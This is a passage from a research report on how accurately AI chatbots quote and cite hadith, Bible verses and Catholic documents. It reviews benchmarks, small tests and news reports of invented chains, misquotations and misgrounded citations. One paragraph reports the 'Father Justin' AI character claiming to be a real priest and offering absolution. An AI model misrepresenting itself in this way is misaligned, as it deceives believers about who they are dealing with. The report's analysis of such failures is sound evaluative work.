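The two studies could both be right, because their settings differ. A chatbot answering a question about kindness can leave out the reference and still produce a good paragraph. A cataloguing task has a field to fill, so a model that doesn't know the answer has to abstain or make something up. Amin al-Maktaba often failed to abstain. The library's books are also more obscure than the ethical topics in the Sydney questions, and some of the library results date from 2023 and 2024, when models were weaker. The checkers had different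 aims too, since the librarians were specialists who recorded striking errors without counting the correct outputs, while the Sydney team tried to describe what was typical.

If the pressure to fill a field explains much of the gap, a user who demands a complete reference would partly be trading omissions for false details. Results from *IslamicLegalBench* are consistent with this. One of its tasks is to name the source of a legal position, and between 24% and 64% of answers contained false information, depending on the model. Those sources are jurists and law books rather than hadith collections, so the figures do not apply directly to hadith citations.

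### What happens when someone asks for the number and the chain

In a small experiment reported in *Analisis Efektivitas dan Akurasi ChatGPT-5.5 dalam Proses Takhrij Hadis*, Aqilah (2026) asked GPT-5.5 Instant to trace a hadith about what to say when someone sneezes. *Takhrij* is the scholarly work of tracing a report to its original books. The instructions asked for each collection, chapter title and number, and told the model to say if it could not find something. Aqilah ran them on two accounts, one with a history of hadith questions and one with none, and checked the results against printed books.

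| Collection | Number from GPT-5.5 | Number in the printed book |
|---|---|---|
| Sahih al-Bukhari | 6224 | Correct |
| Sunan Abu Dawud | 5033 | Correct |
| Sunan al-Tirmidhi | 2738 | 2740 and 2741 |
| Sunan Ibn Majah | 3714 | 3715 |
| Musnad of Ahmad | 9872 | Seven other numbers, from 976 to 23743 |
| Al-Nasa'i | 10067 | 9969, 9981, 9984 and 9989 |

The model named six collections that do contain the report but got only two of the six numbers right. It also named a seventh book, by Abu Nu'aym, where Aqilah found only a report about sneezing during prayer. Two of the wrong numbers are very close and might come from a different edition, but the others are harder to explain. For comparison, Aqilah also used the traditional method, a printed word index, which listed two places in al-Tirmidhi that did not match.

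The errors about the chain of narrators were worse. For one report, the model described Bukhari as a direct student of Abd al-Aziz al-Majishun, who died in the Islamic year 164, thirty years before Bukhari was born. Bukhari received the report through another man, Malik ibn Isma'il. The model also swapped two medieval critics' opinions of Malik and invented remarks by two others. It mostly repeated praise of the narrators and omitted published criticism, including a claim that al-Majishun had not heard reports directly from al-Zuhri, an important early scholar. Such omissions could make a chain look stronger than specialists consider it.

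This was one report and one researcher, so it gives no error rate. Other studies of chains are similarly limited:

- Yılmaz (2025), in *The Problem of Hadith Fabrication with Artificial Intelligence*, asked GPT-4o to write new texts in the style of hadiths, with chains. The model imitated the form convincingly and made no check that the narrators could have met. But it had been told to invent, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would do so for someone who wanted a real report.
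- Ghifari (2025), in *Validitas Data Hadis dalam Praktik Takhrij Hadis Menggunakan ChatGPT*, found that ChatGPT quickly named collections and often gave a grade. It did not trace all of a report's chains or assess the narrators.
- *The Usability of Artificial Intelligence in Isnad Criticism* compares Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human criticism of a single report, about giving alms for every joint in the body.

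El Ganadi also lists invented chains among the recurring failures of language models, on the basis of forthcoming work.

No one appears to have published a figure for how often assistants invent or alter an isnad when ordinary users ask about hadith. The large tests do not measure this, since IslamicEval 2025 did not score narrators and IslamicMMLU, discussed below, removes the chains from its questions. IslamicEval 2026 treats the chain as a separate part of the citation, so its results may provide the first figures.

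A proper measurement would have to distinguish at least three errors. A model can invent a narrator, which a biographical dictionary would usually expose. It can join two real narrators who never met, as GPT-5.5 did with Bukhari and al-Majishun, and their dates or lists of teachers may reveal the mistake. Or it can attach a real chain to the wrong text. Every name and link would then be real, so only a search for that text with that chain would find the error. Hadith scholars have long known about this last problem. In a famous story, perhaps embellished, the scholars of Baghdad tested Bukhari by swapping the chains and texts of a hundred reports, and he matched them all correctly.

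### Recognising a report is easier than sourcing it

*IslamicMMLU*, published in March 2026, uses more questions than the smaller studies, but its task is easier. Of its 10,013 multiple-choice questions, 4,000 concern hadith, divided about equally among four types: naming the collection a report comes from, filling in a missing word, choosing the chapter, and giving the grade. Guessing would score 25%. The table shows six of the 26 systems tested.

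| Percentage correct | Collection | Missing word | Chapter | Grade | All hadith questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.4 | 95.8 | 96.9 | 82.9 | 93.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.7 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 76.3 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5 | 87.6 | 95.2 | 94.0 | 76.1 | 88.2 |
| Fanar-Sadiq | 62.8 | 97.6 | 83.7 | 47.4 | 72.9 |
| ALLaM-7B | 63.1 | 77.8 | 86.3 | 56.4 | 70.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 37.9 | 49.8 | 63.3 | 15.5 | 41.6 |

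Grading was the weakest of the four for 25 of the 26 systems. The exception was GPT-4, which did worst at naming the collection. (The paper's discussion calls chapter questions the hardest, but its own results don't support this.)

Fanar-Sadiq, a version of Fanar with a retrieval system for Islamic texts, had the best score of all 26 systems on missing words, ahead of Gemini. Yet it named the right collection less than two-thirds of the time and the right grade less than half the time. Retrieval probably helped it find the wording, but if so, it did not reliably provide the source or the grade, even though a well-organised hadith database would store all three together.

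Even high scores are weak evidence that a model can write a full citation. The questions about collections give four books to choose from, and none of the 4,000 questions requires a hadith number. GPT-5.5 would have seemed very accurate on Aqilah's sneezing report if she had asked only for the names of the books. ALLaM-7B picked the missing word 77.8% of the time, but only 59% of the hadiths it wrote out in IslamicEval were correct.

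The grading questions also omit the chain of transmission, which is needed to work out a grade in the traditional way. The model therefore has to rely on a verdict from its training data. This is a reasonable test of what models have learned, since users usually supply only the text, but a high score would not show that a model can assess a chain. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

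### Forged reports that are older than AI

About a quarter of the grading questions have "not a hadith" as the right answer. Their texts come from Arabic poems and sayings, and they are easier to recognize than forged hadiths. One of them, "Associate with the boor, and he will treat you roughly", doesn't sound much like the Prophet. Forgers wanted to be believed, so they imitated the style of real hadiths and often attached a chain of respected names.

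Muslims have repeated "Seek knowledge, even as far as China" for centuries, and it appears on posters, in speeches and on many websites. Ibn al-Jawzi, a Baghdad scholar who died in 1201, included it in his book of forged reports, though some other scholars have considered it weak rather than forged. A chatbot could easily quote it in reply to "What is the hadith on seeking knowledge?", one of the Sydney questions.

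Suppose an assistant copies the line exactly from a website and links to the page. The answer still misleads a reader who takes the line for something the Prophet said, even though the model neither fabricated nor misquoted it. Software that compares the wording with a collection of texts might not catch this, because the line also appears in old books, including Ibn al-Jawzi's own. A match shows that the report exists somewhere, but it is useful evidence only when the reader knows which book matched and how scholars grade the report.

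This makes the missing references in the Sydney study more serious. Without citations, "The Prophet said: actions are judged by intentions" and "The Prophet said: seek knowledge, even as far as China" look the same. Full citations would show that the first is graded sound and appears in both Bukhari and Muslim, while the second is disputed and appears in neither. Even if an assistant never invents any wording, always omitting these details leaves readers unable to tell the two apart.

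Researchers have tried to grade hadith automatically, using hand-written rules and several kinds of machine learning. *Fabricating Holiness* points out that most of them tested their systems on reports from hadith books, for which scholars have already published grades. A user could look those up. People need help with reports they meet in social media threads, news articles and speeches, where the wording may be loose and the source missing. A database that includes books of forged reports would help with a widely shared forgery, provided that it displays the grade next to the text. A report that a model has just made up would not be in any database. Its absence from a large database is a strong warning, but not proof, because no digital collection contains every hadith book.

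## Bible verses quoted from memory

Even the best language model misquotes Scripture "at least 15% of the time", according to Bobby Gruenewald, founder and chief executive of the Bible app YouVersion. He made the claim, which circulated in March 2026, in an interview that appears in The Christian Post's *AI’s Bible misquotes range from 15% to 60%, YouVersion CEO says*. The 15% is for the best-performing model quoting the translations most common online. "Some of them", he added, go wrong as much as 60% of the time. English Bibles should still be easier for models to quote than hadiths, because the internet holds many copies of the popular translations, nearly all with numbered verses.

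### The test behind the YouVersion figures

Gruenewald didn't name the models or translations in the interview, or say how many verses anyone had checked. "Some of them" could mean weaker models or less popular Bibles. Israel365 News' *YouVersion CEO* (2026) changed "the best model" to "the best AI models" and said that some err 60% of the time, which sounds harsher than his original claim.

Gruenewald also doesn't say whether a wrong comma counts as a misquotation. He may well be counting commas, since he believes every word and punctuation mark matters in a Bible translation. The Christian Post concedes that some of the errors may involve commas or small changes of wording.

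The figures probably come from Gloo, a technology company that serves churches. The notes to a podcast episode, *Generative AI and the Future of the Church with Bobby Gruenewald*, credit Gloo with "an AI study on Bible accuracy", and one chapter of the episode is titled "Scripture Accuracy: 85% Isn't Good Enough", which implies a 15% error rate. This study is separate from Gloo's regular benchmark. The scores that Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) compares over time measure human flourishing and a Christian worldview, not quotation errors. Until someone can match the 15% and 60% to a list of verses and a marking rule, they are best treated as one well-placed executive's claim.

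Better figures may be coming. *Verfälscht ChatGPT die Bibel?* (2026), a German summary of a November 2026 interview, reports that YouVersion is working with AI companies on benchmarks for Bible quotation. In the interview itself, Christianity Today's *YouVersion’s Biggest Problem Is Claude, ChatGPT Misquoting the Bible* (2026), Gruenewald warns that chatbots could undo the work of Bible translators for a generation.

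Gruenewald has acted on this worry. YouVersion built a prototype chatbot several years ago but never released it, because the team did not trust its accuracy. He has two further reasons for holding back. Users tend to give spiritual authority to anything they read inside a Bible app, and a person with suicidal thoughts needs a trained human being. YouVersion does use AI for search. Someone looking for comfort in grief gets more fitting verses than a keyword search would find, but the reply is the stored Bible text, with no generated answer around it. This design prevents invented wording, although the search can still return a verse that doesn't suit the question. (The refusal covers only YouVersion's own chatbot, since the company also has an app inside ChatGPT.)

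### Eleven models and six tasks in 2024

The most detailed public test is small and, by the standards of this field, old. In December 2024 Benjamin Kaiser gave 11 models six tasks, using the setting that always takes the most probable token. This is the test that Best of AI summarised, but the results for each task are more informative:

| Task | Translation | Models that passed, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
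| Quote Obadiah 16 | NIV | 3 |
| Quote John 3:16 | NIV | 10 |
| Give the verse after 2 Chronicles 11:13 | KJV | 7 |
| Quote Lamentations 3:19–24 | KJV | 8 |
| Quote the whole of Romans 6 | KJV | 10 |
| Find the verse about the earth being full of the knowledge of God's glory | None | 11 |

Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed every task. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed only on Obadiah. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that did badly in IslamicEval, passed two tasks, quoting John 3:16 and finding the reference.

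The wrong answers include most of the errors described at the start of this report. Llama 3.3 70B wrote "one and only begotten Son" in John 3:16, blending the NIV and the KJV. Asked for Obadiah 16, the same model gave verse 15 with one extra word. Llama 3.1 8B started Lamentations 3 at verse 1 instead of verse 19, and after a few lines it switched to a sentence from Job about flesh "clothed with worms". For Obadiah 16, it invented a line about the destruction of Tahpanhes, an Egyptian city that Obadiah never mentions.

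Gemini 1.5 Flash made a less obvious mistake in the Chronicles task. In the real verse, the Levites leave their land because King Jeroboam and his sons have thrown them out of the priesthood. Gemini quoted the first half correctly, then wrote that they left because "their bread was not found". This would fool more readers than the line about Tahpanhes, because it begins as a real verse and gives a believable reason.

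All 11 models found the right reference in the last task, but the task was a single question about a famous verse (presumably Habakkuk 2:14). We can infer little from it about the other 31,000 or so verses in the Bible, so it is only weak evidence against the earlier argument that references are harder to recall than wording.

Five quotations per model are also too few to disprove Gruenewald's claim. If a model misquotes 15% of verses, the chance that it gets five randomly chosen passages right is

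$$0.85^5 \approx 0.44$$

One perfect score would be unremarkable. Three would have about a 9% chance if the models' errors were independent, but models with similar training data probably get the same verses right. A model would have to quote 19 random verses without a mistake before we could reject a 15% error rate at the usual 5% threshold.

### Obadiah 16 under three marking rules

A tester can mark the same answer right or wrong depending on the scoring rule. *Exact match* requires every letter and punctuation mark to agree with the named edition. A looser rule ignores punctuation and compares only the words. *Match of meaning* accepts any wording that conveys the same thing, and a person or another model has to judge whether it does.

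The NIV's Obadiah 16 opens "Just as you drank on my holy hill". All the answers below except the first come from Kaiser's test.

| Answer | Exact match | Words only | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NIV text with a comma in place of its semicolon (a made-up example) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Llama 3.1 70B: "Just as you have drunk on my holy hill", then the NIV text | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku: "As you have drunk on my holy mountain", then the NIV text | Fail | Fail | Pass |
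| Llama 3.3 70B: the text of verse 15 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Llama 3.1 8B: the destruction of Tahpanhes | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Eight of the 11 models got at least one word of this verse wrong, an error rate of 73%. In six of those eight versions, the nations still drink on God's holy hill or mountain and then vanish as if they had never existed. Counting those six as correct would lower the error rate to 18%.

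The same thing happens across the whole test. Excluding the task about the reference, the 11 models gave 55 quotations. Kaiser failed 17 of them (31%), all with at least one wrong word. On a generous reading, only five of the 55 (9%) have the wrong meaning: the last two in the table, the Levites' missing bread, and Llama 3.1 8B's attempts at Chronicles and Lamentations.

It is less clear how Kaiser treated punctuation, because his results page prints the models' wording only for failures. He may have ignored it, since his expected text for the Chronicles verse has no punctuation at the end, where the KJV has a colon. A strict comparison would have failed any model that copied the KJV perfectly.

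Marking by meaning is too lenient when a question asks for a particular translation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer is a good translation of Obadiah, but it is not the NIV's wording, which the question asked for. A pastor who put it on a slide labelled "NIV" would be misquoting the NIV, even though the slide would not mislead the congregation about the prophet's message.

Exact match can mark a correctly worded quotation as wrong because of its final punctuation. Many KJV verses end in a colon or comma because the sentence continues into the next verse, but anyone quoting such a verse on its own would normally end it with a full stop.

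Still, Gruenewald is right that a comma can matter. In Luke 23:43, most English Bibles have Jesus say "Truly I tell you, today you will be with me in paradise". The Jehovah's Witnesses' translation moves the comma to after "today", so Jesus no longer says when this will happen. The earliest Greek manuscripts have almost no punctuation, so translators have to decide where the comma goes, and a model that misplaces it overrides their decision. But few commas affect doctrine this much, so a useful test would report wording and punctuation errors separately.

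The error rate depends as much on the length of the passage being scored as on the scoring rule. Llama 3.1 8B failed Romans 6, but its answer differs from the KJV in only three places in a chapter of about 480 words. In one, it has "in Christ Jesus our Lord" instead of "through Jesus Christ our Lord". Its error rate is 100% counted by chapter, 13% by verse (3 of 23) and about 2% by word. Gruenewald's "15% of the time" could refer to any of these units, although the verse seems the most natural.

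### A satisfied user

By contrast, Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger describes chatbots' Bible quotation as "stunningly accurate" in *How to set up your LLM as a Bible study tutor*, and recommends using them to read the Bible from beginning to end. The worst errors he has caught are wrong punctuation at the ends of verses and, once, a parenthetical clause omitted without an ellipsis. His post has no date, but it mentions Claude 4.6, so he was probably using models from 2026.

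Sanger's models may have looked up verses rather than quoted them from memory. His standing instructions, which he also offers to his readers, ask for quotations from the New King James Version (NKJV), or from the NIV where the NKJV is obscure. They also tell the model to double-check its quotations, to search the web if it is at all unsure, and to consult BibleHub, a site with many translations. A model that follows these instructions will often copy a verse from a web page. Sanger's experience is therefore good evidence about a carefully configured assistant, but weaker evidence about what a model can recall from memory.

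Sanger also reports only the errors he noticed. A missing clause is easy to spot with a Bible open, but a reader could miss "holy mountain" for "holy hill" without comparing the texts word by word. One of his sample answers, from Claude, quotes the boys who mock the prophet Elisha as saying "Go up, thou bald head". That is the KJV's wording, and the NKJV has "Go up, you baldhead!" Claude may have chosen the KJV deliberately, because the answer was discussing that translation. But a strict marker using the NKJV would have counted the quotation as an error, which Sanger did not.

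### How both accounts could be true

If a model got every word right but ended 15% of its verses with the wrong punctuation mark, a tester using exact match would report a 15% error rate, and a reader like Sanger would call the quotations superb apart from some punctuation. The two men say almost exactly this. Both could be right under this explanation, but nothing in Gruenewald's interviews confirms it.

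The choice of verses could produce a gap of the same size. In Kaiser's test, 1 of 11 models failed on John 3:16 and 8 of 11 failed on Obadiah 16, although both questions asked for the NIV. If a share $f$ of the verses in a test were as hard as Obadiah 16 and the rest were as easy as John 3:16, the average error rate for these models would be

$$\frac{8}{11}f + \frac{1}{11}(1-f)$$

This gives 15% when about 9% of the verses are hard, and 60% when 80% are. Real verses vary more than this, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on whether a tester picks from a list of favourite verses or from the whole Bible. Someone asking a chatbot about grief or forgiveness will mostly get favourites. Sanger recommends reading straight through, so he should meet more obscure verses, which counts in favour of his account.

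The choice of translation also matters. The KJV is out of copyright in most of the world, so websites have copied it freely for decades, and its old-fashioned language makes it harder to confuse with modern Bibles. The NIV shares much of its vocabulary with other modern translations. Gemini 1.5 Flash's answer to the Obadiah question is closer to the English Standard Version than to the NIV. Kaiser never asked for the same verse in two translations, so his results don't isolate this effect.

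Model size is a weaker explanation for the disagreement. It explains much of the variation in Kaiser's results, and could explain the 60% if Gruenewald meant small models. But he applied the 15% to the best model available, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes on Kaiser's passages more than a year before Gruenewald's interview. The best models are unlikely to have become worse at quoting popular translations since then. The 15% seems more likely to come from strict marking or a sample with many obscure verses.

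A large model will probably get every word right when quoting a well-known verse from a popular translation. Errors are much more likely with a verse from one of the minor prophets, a less common translation, or a small model running on a phone.

### Where the invented John 5:5 came from

News stories about misquotation often include an example of fabrication. Israel365 News puts the "Mocker of Defamers" version of John 5:5 next to Gruenewald's figures and attributes it to ChatGPT, but doesn't say when ChatGPT produced it. A reader in March 2026 could easily assume that it came from a current chatbot.

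An article by Jeremy Hodes in the July–September 2023 issue of *Evangelical Missions Quarterly* lists five fake Bible verses. Hodes worked on AI at SIL International, a Bible translation organisation. He attributed the verses to "an early version of the AI model behind ChatGPT" and wrote that ChatGPT itself "no longer makes up Bible verses".

Hodes doesn't name the model. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 on a GPT-3.5 model, a descendant of 2020's GPT-3, so an "early version" most likely means a GPT-3 or early GPT-3.5 model from 2022 or before. The verse illustrates how fabrication works but is almost no evidence of how often it happens now. Hodes's reassurance was also too broad. Llama 3.1 8B invented its line about Tahpanhes more than a year later, although it was much smaller than the models behind ChatGPT.

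Israel365 News gives a second example, which it credits to Fox News. A chatbot attributed the words "there is no man or woman" to Jesus, and Israel365 News comments that no such verse exists in any Christian or Jewish Bible. No verse has that exact wording, but Paul writes in Galatians 3:28 that there is neither male nor female in Christ, so the chatbot may have paraphrased a real verse and attributed it to the wrong speaker. If so, the remedy is different, because a search for similar passages would have found Galatians but could not have found a source for the "Mocker of Defamers".

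### Newer models, other translations and other languages

Published measurements of exact Bible recall by the leading models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The exact-match scores that Alghifari and colleagues reported for the Quran are a poor guide to recall of English Bibles, because English Bibles vary in spelling, punctuation and translation.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) provides some indirect evidence of how well models recall the Bible. The study measured the probability that a model, given 50 tokens from a book, would produce the next 50 exactly. As a control, it included four books published in 2025, after every model in the study had been released, so nothing original in those books could have been in the training data. A few passages still came out as highly memorised. One was a quotation from Deuteronomy in the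 KJV, which several models had memorised and must have learned from other copies. Strong recall of the KJV therefore extends beyond its few best-known verses.

Fifty tokens of the right text are a generous hint, however. They fix the translation and the place in the book, whereas someone who asks for "Obadiah 16" supplies only a name and a number. Kaiser's results show a similar difference. Seven models could continue from an obscure verse in Chronicles when they had its text in front of them, but only three could produce an obscure verse in Obadiah from its number. (The two tasks used different translations, which may explain part of the gap.)

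Other projects measure related skills:

- Choi (2024), in *When Large Language Models Meet Religious Text*, tested how well models answer questions with Bible verses. The best commercial models scored 62.5 on factual questions and 58.5 on theological ones. A model can choose a suitable verse and still misquote it, so these scores don't measure wording.
- BibleBench's *A Benchmark for Biblical Literacy* sets out plans for a test in which four language models and a panel of human scholars will mark answers separately. Its rules require genuine quotations, but it has no separate score for exact wording and no results so far. The language models may also miss blended translations, unless they look each verse up instead of relying on their own memory.
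- The General Conference of Seventh-day Adventists' *June 2026 EGW Writings AI Research Study* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, ChatGPT 5.5 and a dedicated tool on the writings of Ellen White, a founder of the Adventist church. The testers asked for quotations, references and context, then checked the answers against the official online edition. Seven questions are too few for a reliable error rate, but the same method would work for the Bible.

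A Bible version of this test would need only about 550 verses, chosen at random from the whole Bible, to measure an error rate near 15% to within three percentage points. The tester would have to name the translation in every question. Web search would also have to be off for each model, or the result would mix recall with retrieval, as Sanger's experience does.

Less common translations and other languages are a larger gap in the testing. Kaiser tested two English Bibles. YouVersion offers developers 1,487 Bibles in 1,283 languages, and most of those Bibles have far fewer copies online than the KJV.

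The closest evidence concerns novels and other literature. *OWL* (2025) tested models on excerpts from 20 books in ten languages, including new translations into Yoruba, Setswana and four other languages with little text online. The models had to name the book, fill in a missing character name or continue the passage. They consistently recalled content across languages, even where the training data probably contained no translation of the book.

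This ability could make misquotation more likely in those languages. A model that has learned the story of Obadiah from English text and can write Yoruba could produce its own translation of the verse when someone asks for the Yoruba Bible. The result might be faithful in meaning but match no printed edition. A Yoruba speaker who knew the verse by heart would notice, but someone reading it for the first time would have no reason to doubt that it came from the Bible their church uses.

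## Magisterium AI and citations of the Catholic catechism

Magisterium AI is a Catholic chatbot that searches a collection of church documents before it answers, so it should rely less on quoting from memory. The *magisterium* is the Church's authority to teach, and also the teaching itself. Longbeard, a technology company founded by Matthew Harvey Sanders, launched the chatbot in July 2023.

### How Magisterium AI answers

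Soon after the launch, The Pillar, a Catholic news site, reported that Magisterium AI's collection had 456 documents, including the Bible, the Catechism, the Code of Canon Law (the Church's main legal code) and 90 encyclicals (papal letters on doctrine). *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (Ang, 2025) gives a total of 26,323 for late April 2025. The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025) put the total at 27,000 that July, and in 2026 ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported more than 32,000.

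The contents of Magisterium AI's collection changed as it grew. By April 2024, it held more than 5,700 official church documents and more than 2,300 works of theology and philosophy, according to Catholic News Service's *Catholic chat bot* (2024). More than a quarter of the collection was therefore the work of individual thinkers. A link to one of those works shows that a Catholic author held a view, but doesn't show that the Church teaches it.

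Journalists often describe the chatbot as "trained on" these documents, the same phrase that left it unclear whether QuranGPT looks anything up. Here it seems to mean retrieval. Magisterium AI's app store listing mentions a "vector database", which is a collection that software can search by meaning. The notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *What is Catholic AI?*, a podcast interview with Sanders, add that fine-tuning did not work for Longbeard's purposes. The sentences themselves come from general models, since Forbes Hrvatska's *Ovaj startup razvija katoličku verziju ChatGPT-a* reports that the chatbot runs on Gemini and GPT. (Longbeard is also training a model of its own, called Ephrem, for release in 2027.)

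Longbeard restricts what Magisterium AI searches, but it can't restrict what Gemini and GPT have learned from the internet. Two of Ang's examples show the chatbot using outside material. In May 2025 it gave him detailed advice on whether a Catholic should watch *Titanic* or *Game of Thrones*, which encyclicals don't discuss. For *Conclave*, a 2024 film, it relied largely on a web search. Users can trace claims that have a link, but claims without one may come from any source.

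### "Doesn't hallucinate"

Sanders told The Pillar in 2023 that Magisterium AI "doesn't hallucinate (make stuff up)" and that its citations show where its answers come from. But in National Catholic Register's *Magisterium AI*, Michael Baggot, a priest and bioethicist who advised the project, said that any generative AI system can hallucinate and that users should always check the original documents. By April 2024 Sanders had narrowed his claim, telling a conference in Rome that his team had greatly reduced the rate of hallucinations and that the product was still in beta and needed improvement.

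A single invented sentence would disprove the first claim. The second is much easier to believe but harder to check, because checking it requires error rates from before and after the changes. Longbeard does not appear to have published either. Ang had access to the company's investor presentation and more than 350 user comments, but he doesn't report an error rate.

Linked citations make invented documents less likely. If the software builds each link from its own record of what it retrieved, the model has no opportunity to invent a document. It can still misread a real one or add a claim that the document doesn't support.

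### The Pillar's contest

The Pillar asked Magisterium AI and Angela Franks, a professor at St. John's Seminary in Boston, the same seven theology questions. It also put four canon law questions to the chatbot and to Timothy Olson, chancellor of the Diocese of Fargo in North Dakota. It asked for answers of four or five sentences. The experts had less than an hour for their sets, while the chatbot usually took a minute or two per question.

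The Pillar's writers judged the answers knowing who had written each one, and admitted that they were probably rooting for the humans. Franks won on theology, 6 to 1.5, and Olson won on canon law, 4 to 0. Some of the theology points were a matter of taste. A near-tie on the vocation of Christians went to Franks because ties went to the human, and she got half a point on drunkenness for being funny. The canon law result is more serious because most of those questions have settled answers.

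| Question | Fault in the chatbot's answer | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Can a 40-year-old unmarried woman become a deacon? | Yes, because the Code has no gender restriction (canon 1024 restricts ordination to baptised men) | False claim about a real source |
| What is the difference between ordinary and vicarious power? | Treats vicarious power as acting for the pope in particular (a vicar general acts for his bishop) | Error of law |
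| What makes a valid marriage? | Applies Catholic rules about the ceremony to everyone | Real rule, applied too widely |
| What is baptism, canonically? | Digresses into the duties of midwives | Irrelevant material |
| How does Jesus save us? | Leaves out the competing theories | Omission |

In its answer about deacons, the chatbot correctly said that an unmarried man must publicly accept celibacy before becoming a permanent deacon, but it wrongly concluded that the Code of Canon Law has no rule about gender. Canon 1024, which would have corrected the answer, was in the chatbot's collection, but the search may not have fetched it. Retrieval is poorly suited to showing that a book lacks a rule, because that requires searching the whole book rather than a few passages.

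The Pillar left the chatbot's footnotes out of its article, mentioning only that there were three to five for every question, so we can't tell whether one cited the canon on celibacy for this answer. If one did, it was a misgrounded citation, meaning a citation of a real source that does not support the claim. Without the footnotes, the test also provides no evidence about invented references or wrong paragraph numbers. The only catechism references a reader can check are from Franks, who quoted paragraphs 1213 and 622 accurately.

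The response also ended with a statement that the "current resources" had no precise answer to the question. That was a reason to abstain, but the chatbot had already answered yes. Magisterium AI fairly clearly failed this test of whether it "doesn't make stuff up", even though every document involved may have been real.

### Three hard questions in *Scientia et Fides*

Ang, who teaches at the Pontifical University of the Holy Cross in Rome, published a more favourable assessment in the journal *Scientia et Fides*. He declares no conflict of interest, but he relied on confidential material from Longbeard, and Sanders was one of the people who commented on an earlier version. In January 2025 he put three difficult questions to Magisterium AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Truthly, another Catholic app:

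- How does Pope Francis's remark that "all religions are paths to reach God" fit with earlier teaching that the one true religion subsists in the Catholic Church?
- How does the revised catechism paragraph on the death penalty fit with Thomas Aquinas, who defended executing dangerous offenders?
- Can a priest ordain others, given that popes in the fifteenth century allowed some abbots to do so?

He preferred Magisterium AI's answer to ChatGPT's on the first and third questions. On the second he found them comparable, though Magisterium AI's was better organised. Gemini declined to answer the first two questions. These are one scholar's judgements of single answers, and he did not count citation errors. He also supplied the key quotations in his questions, so the assistants mainly had to reconcile texts rather than find or recall them.

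The excerpts Ang prints contain no invented documents or wrong catechism numbers. ChatGPT's worst answer was the doctrinal claim that an ordination by one of these abbots would be invalid. Ang points out that the Church has never declared the historical ordinations invalid. Magisterium AI attributed the exceptions to the pastoral needs of monasteries, which Ang found plausible, but it cited only the Code of Canon Law. No source was attached to the explanation itself, so it was unsupported rather than misgrounded.

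Truthly cast doubt on a real quotation, describing the pope's remark as "purportedly" his even though the question included a reference. An assistant that labels every quotation as doubtful would never present an invented one as real, but it would be useless for checking real ones.

The death penalty question, as printed in Ang's article, also miscites Aquinas. It attributes the quoted passage to *Summa Theologiae* I, question 64, article 2, which is about whether demons can turn from evil. The passage is in the second half of the second part (II-II), which also has a question 64. None of the excerpts from the three assistants that answered mentions the error. This doesn't prove that the assistants missed it, because the full answers aren't shown and the error may have entered the article later. It would be easy to build a proper test from such an error, much as Abtahi and colleagues did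 with Quran verses.

In July 2023 Magisterium AI explained why women cannot be priests by quoting a line, credited to Aquinas, that women are in a "state of subjection". The article includes a user's complaint about this quotation, which was real but badly chosen. The attribution also needs qualification, because the line is from a supplement that Aquinas's disciples compiled after his death. By May 2025 the chatbot answered the same question using a 1994 letter by John Paul II and the Catechism. Longbeard can evidently fix an answer once a user complains, but one correction doesn't show how many similar answers remain.

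### When an article becomes "the Church teaches"

Two years after The Pillar's test, Magisterium AI drew the opposite complaint over women deacons. In Religion News Service's *The dangers of letting AI represent Catholic teaching*, Zagano (2025) describes asking the chatbot three times what the Church teaches about them. It replied that the Church "definitively teaches" that women cannot be ordained as deacons, citing two recent articles from an academic journal she calls conservative.

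Zagano has long argued for women deacons, and part of her column is a dispute over doctrine and history that checking citations could not settle. Her narrower point is easier to assess. A journal article can show what its author thinks, and it may quote a binding church document, but it cannot make a teaching definitive. If the two articles were the only support, the citation was misgrounded. The Vatican's own position supports her on this point. In December 2025 it published the findings of a study commission that opposed ordaining women as deacons but did not call its judgement definitive.

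The chatbot's 2023 answer was wrong about current law. Its 2025 answer was right about the law but apparently overstated how settled the teaching is. A larger collection of texts could explain the change. The first search did not use a canon that was in the collection, and the second returned both scholarly articles and official texts without distinguishing between them.

Some faith-specific failures have nothing to do with quotation. In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends Catholic belief, launched "Father Justin", an AI character dressed as a priest. Users reported that it claimed to be a real priest, offered to absolve their sins, and approved of baptising a baby with Gatorade. Catholic Answers removed the clerical collar and the title within days. Checking its quotations would not have helped, because the problems were the role it played and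 the doctrine it taught. (On baptism, at least, Magisterium AI had done better in The Pillar's test, where it required "true water".)

### Paragraph 2267 and the problem of dates

Paragraph 2267 of the Catechism, on the death penalty, has had three wordings since 1992:

| Version | What paragraph 2267 teaches |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Authorities should use only bloodless means if these are enough to protect people |
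| 1997 | Execution is not excluded if it is the only way to defend lives, but such cases are very rare or practically non-existent |
| 2018 | The death penalty is inadmissible, and the Church works to abolish it worldwide |

An assistant that quotes the 1997 text exactly and gives the right paragraph number still gets the current teaching wrong. A checker that uses a 1997 edition would approve the answer, so only a checker that has the date of each version can find the error.

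Ang's death penalty question doesn't measure how often this happens, because he included the revised wording in it. He recommends that Catholic systems cite the revised paragraph, as part of a general rule that newer texts should outrank those they replace. Longbeard had the same aim from the start. Sanders told the National Catholic Register that a newer document would take precedence when it updated a canon or a doctrine, but conceded that this worked "okay some of the time".

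In April 2024, Catholic News Service reported that Magisterium AI answered "no" when asked whether a priest can bless people in a same-sex relationship. That was the position of the Vatican's doctrinal office in 2021, but in December 2023 the office issued a declaration, *Fiducia Supplicans*, that allowed some informal blessings. Magisterium AI's document collection may have lacked the declaration, or its search may have ranked the 2021 document higher.

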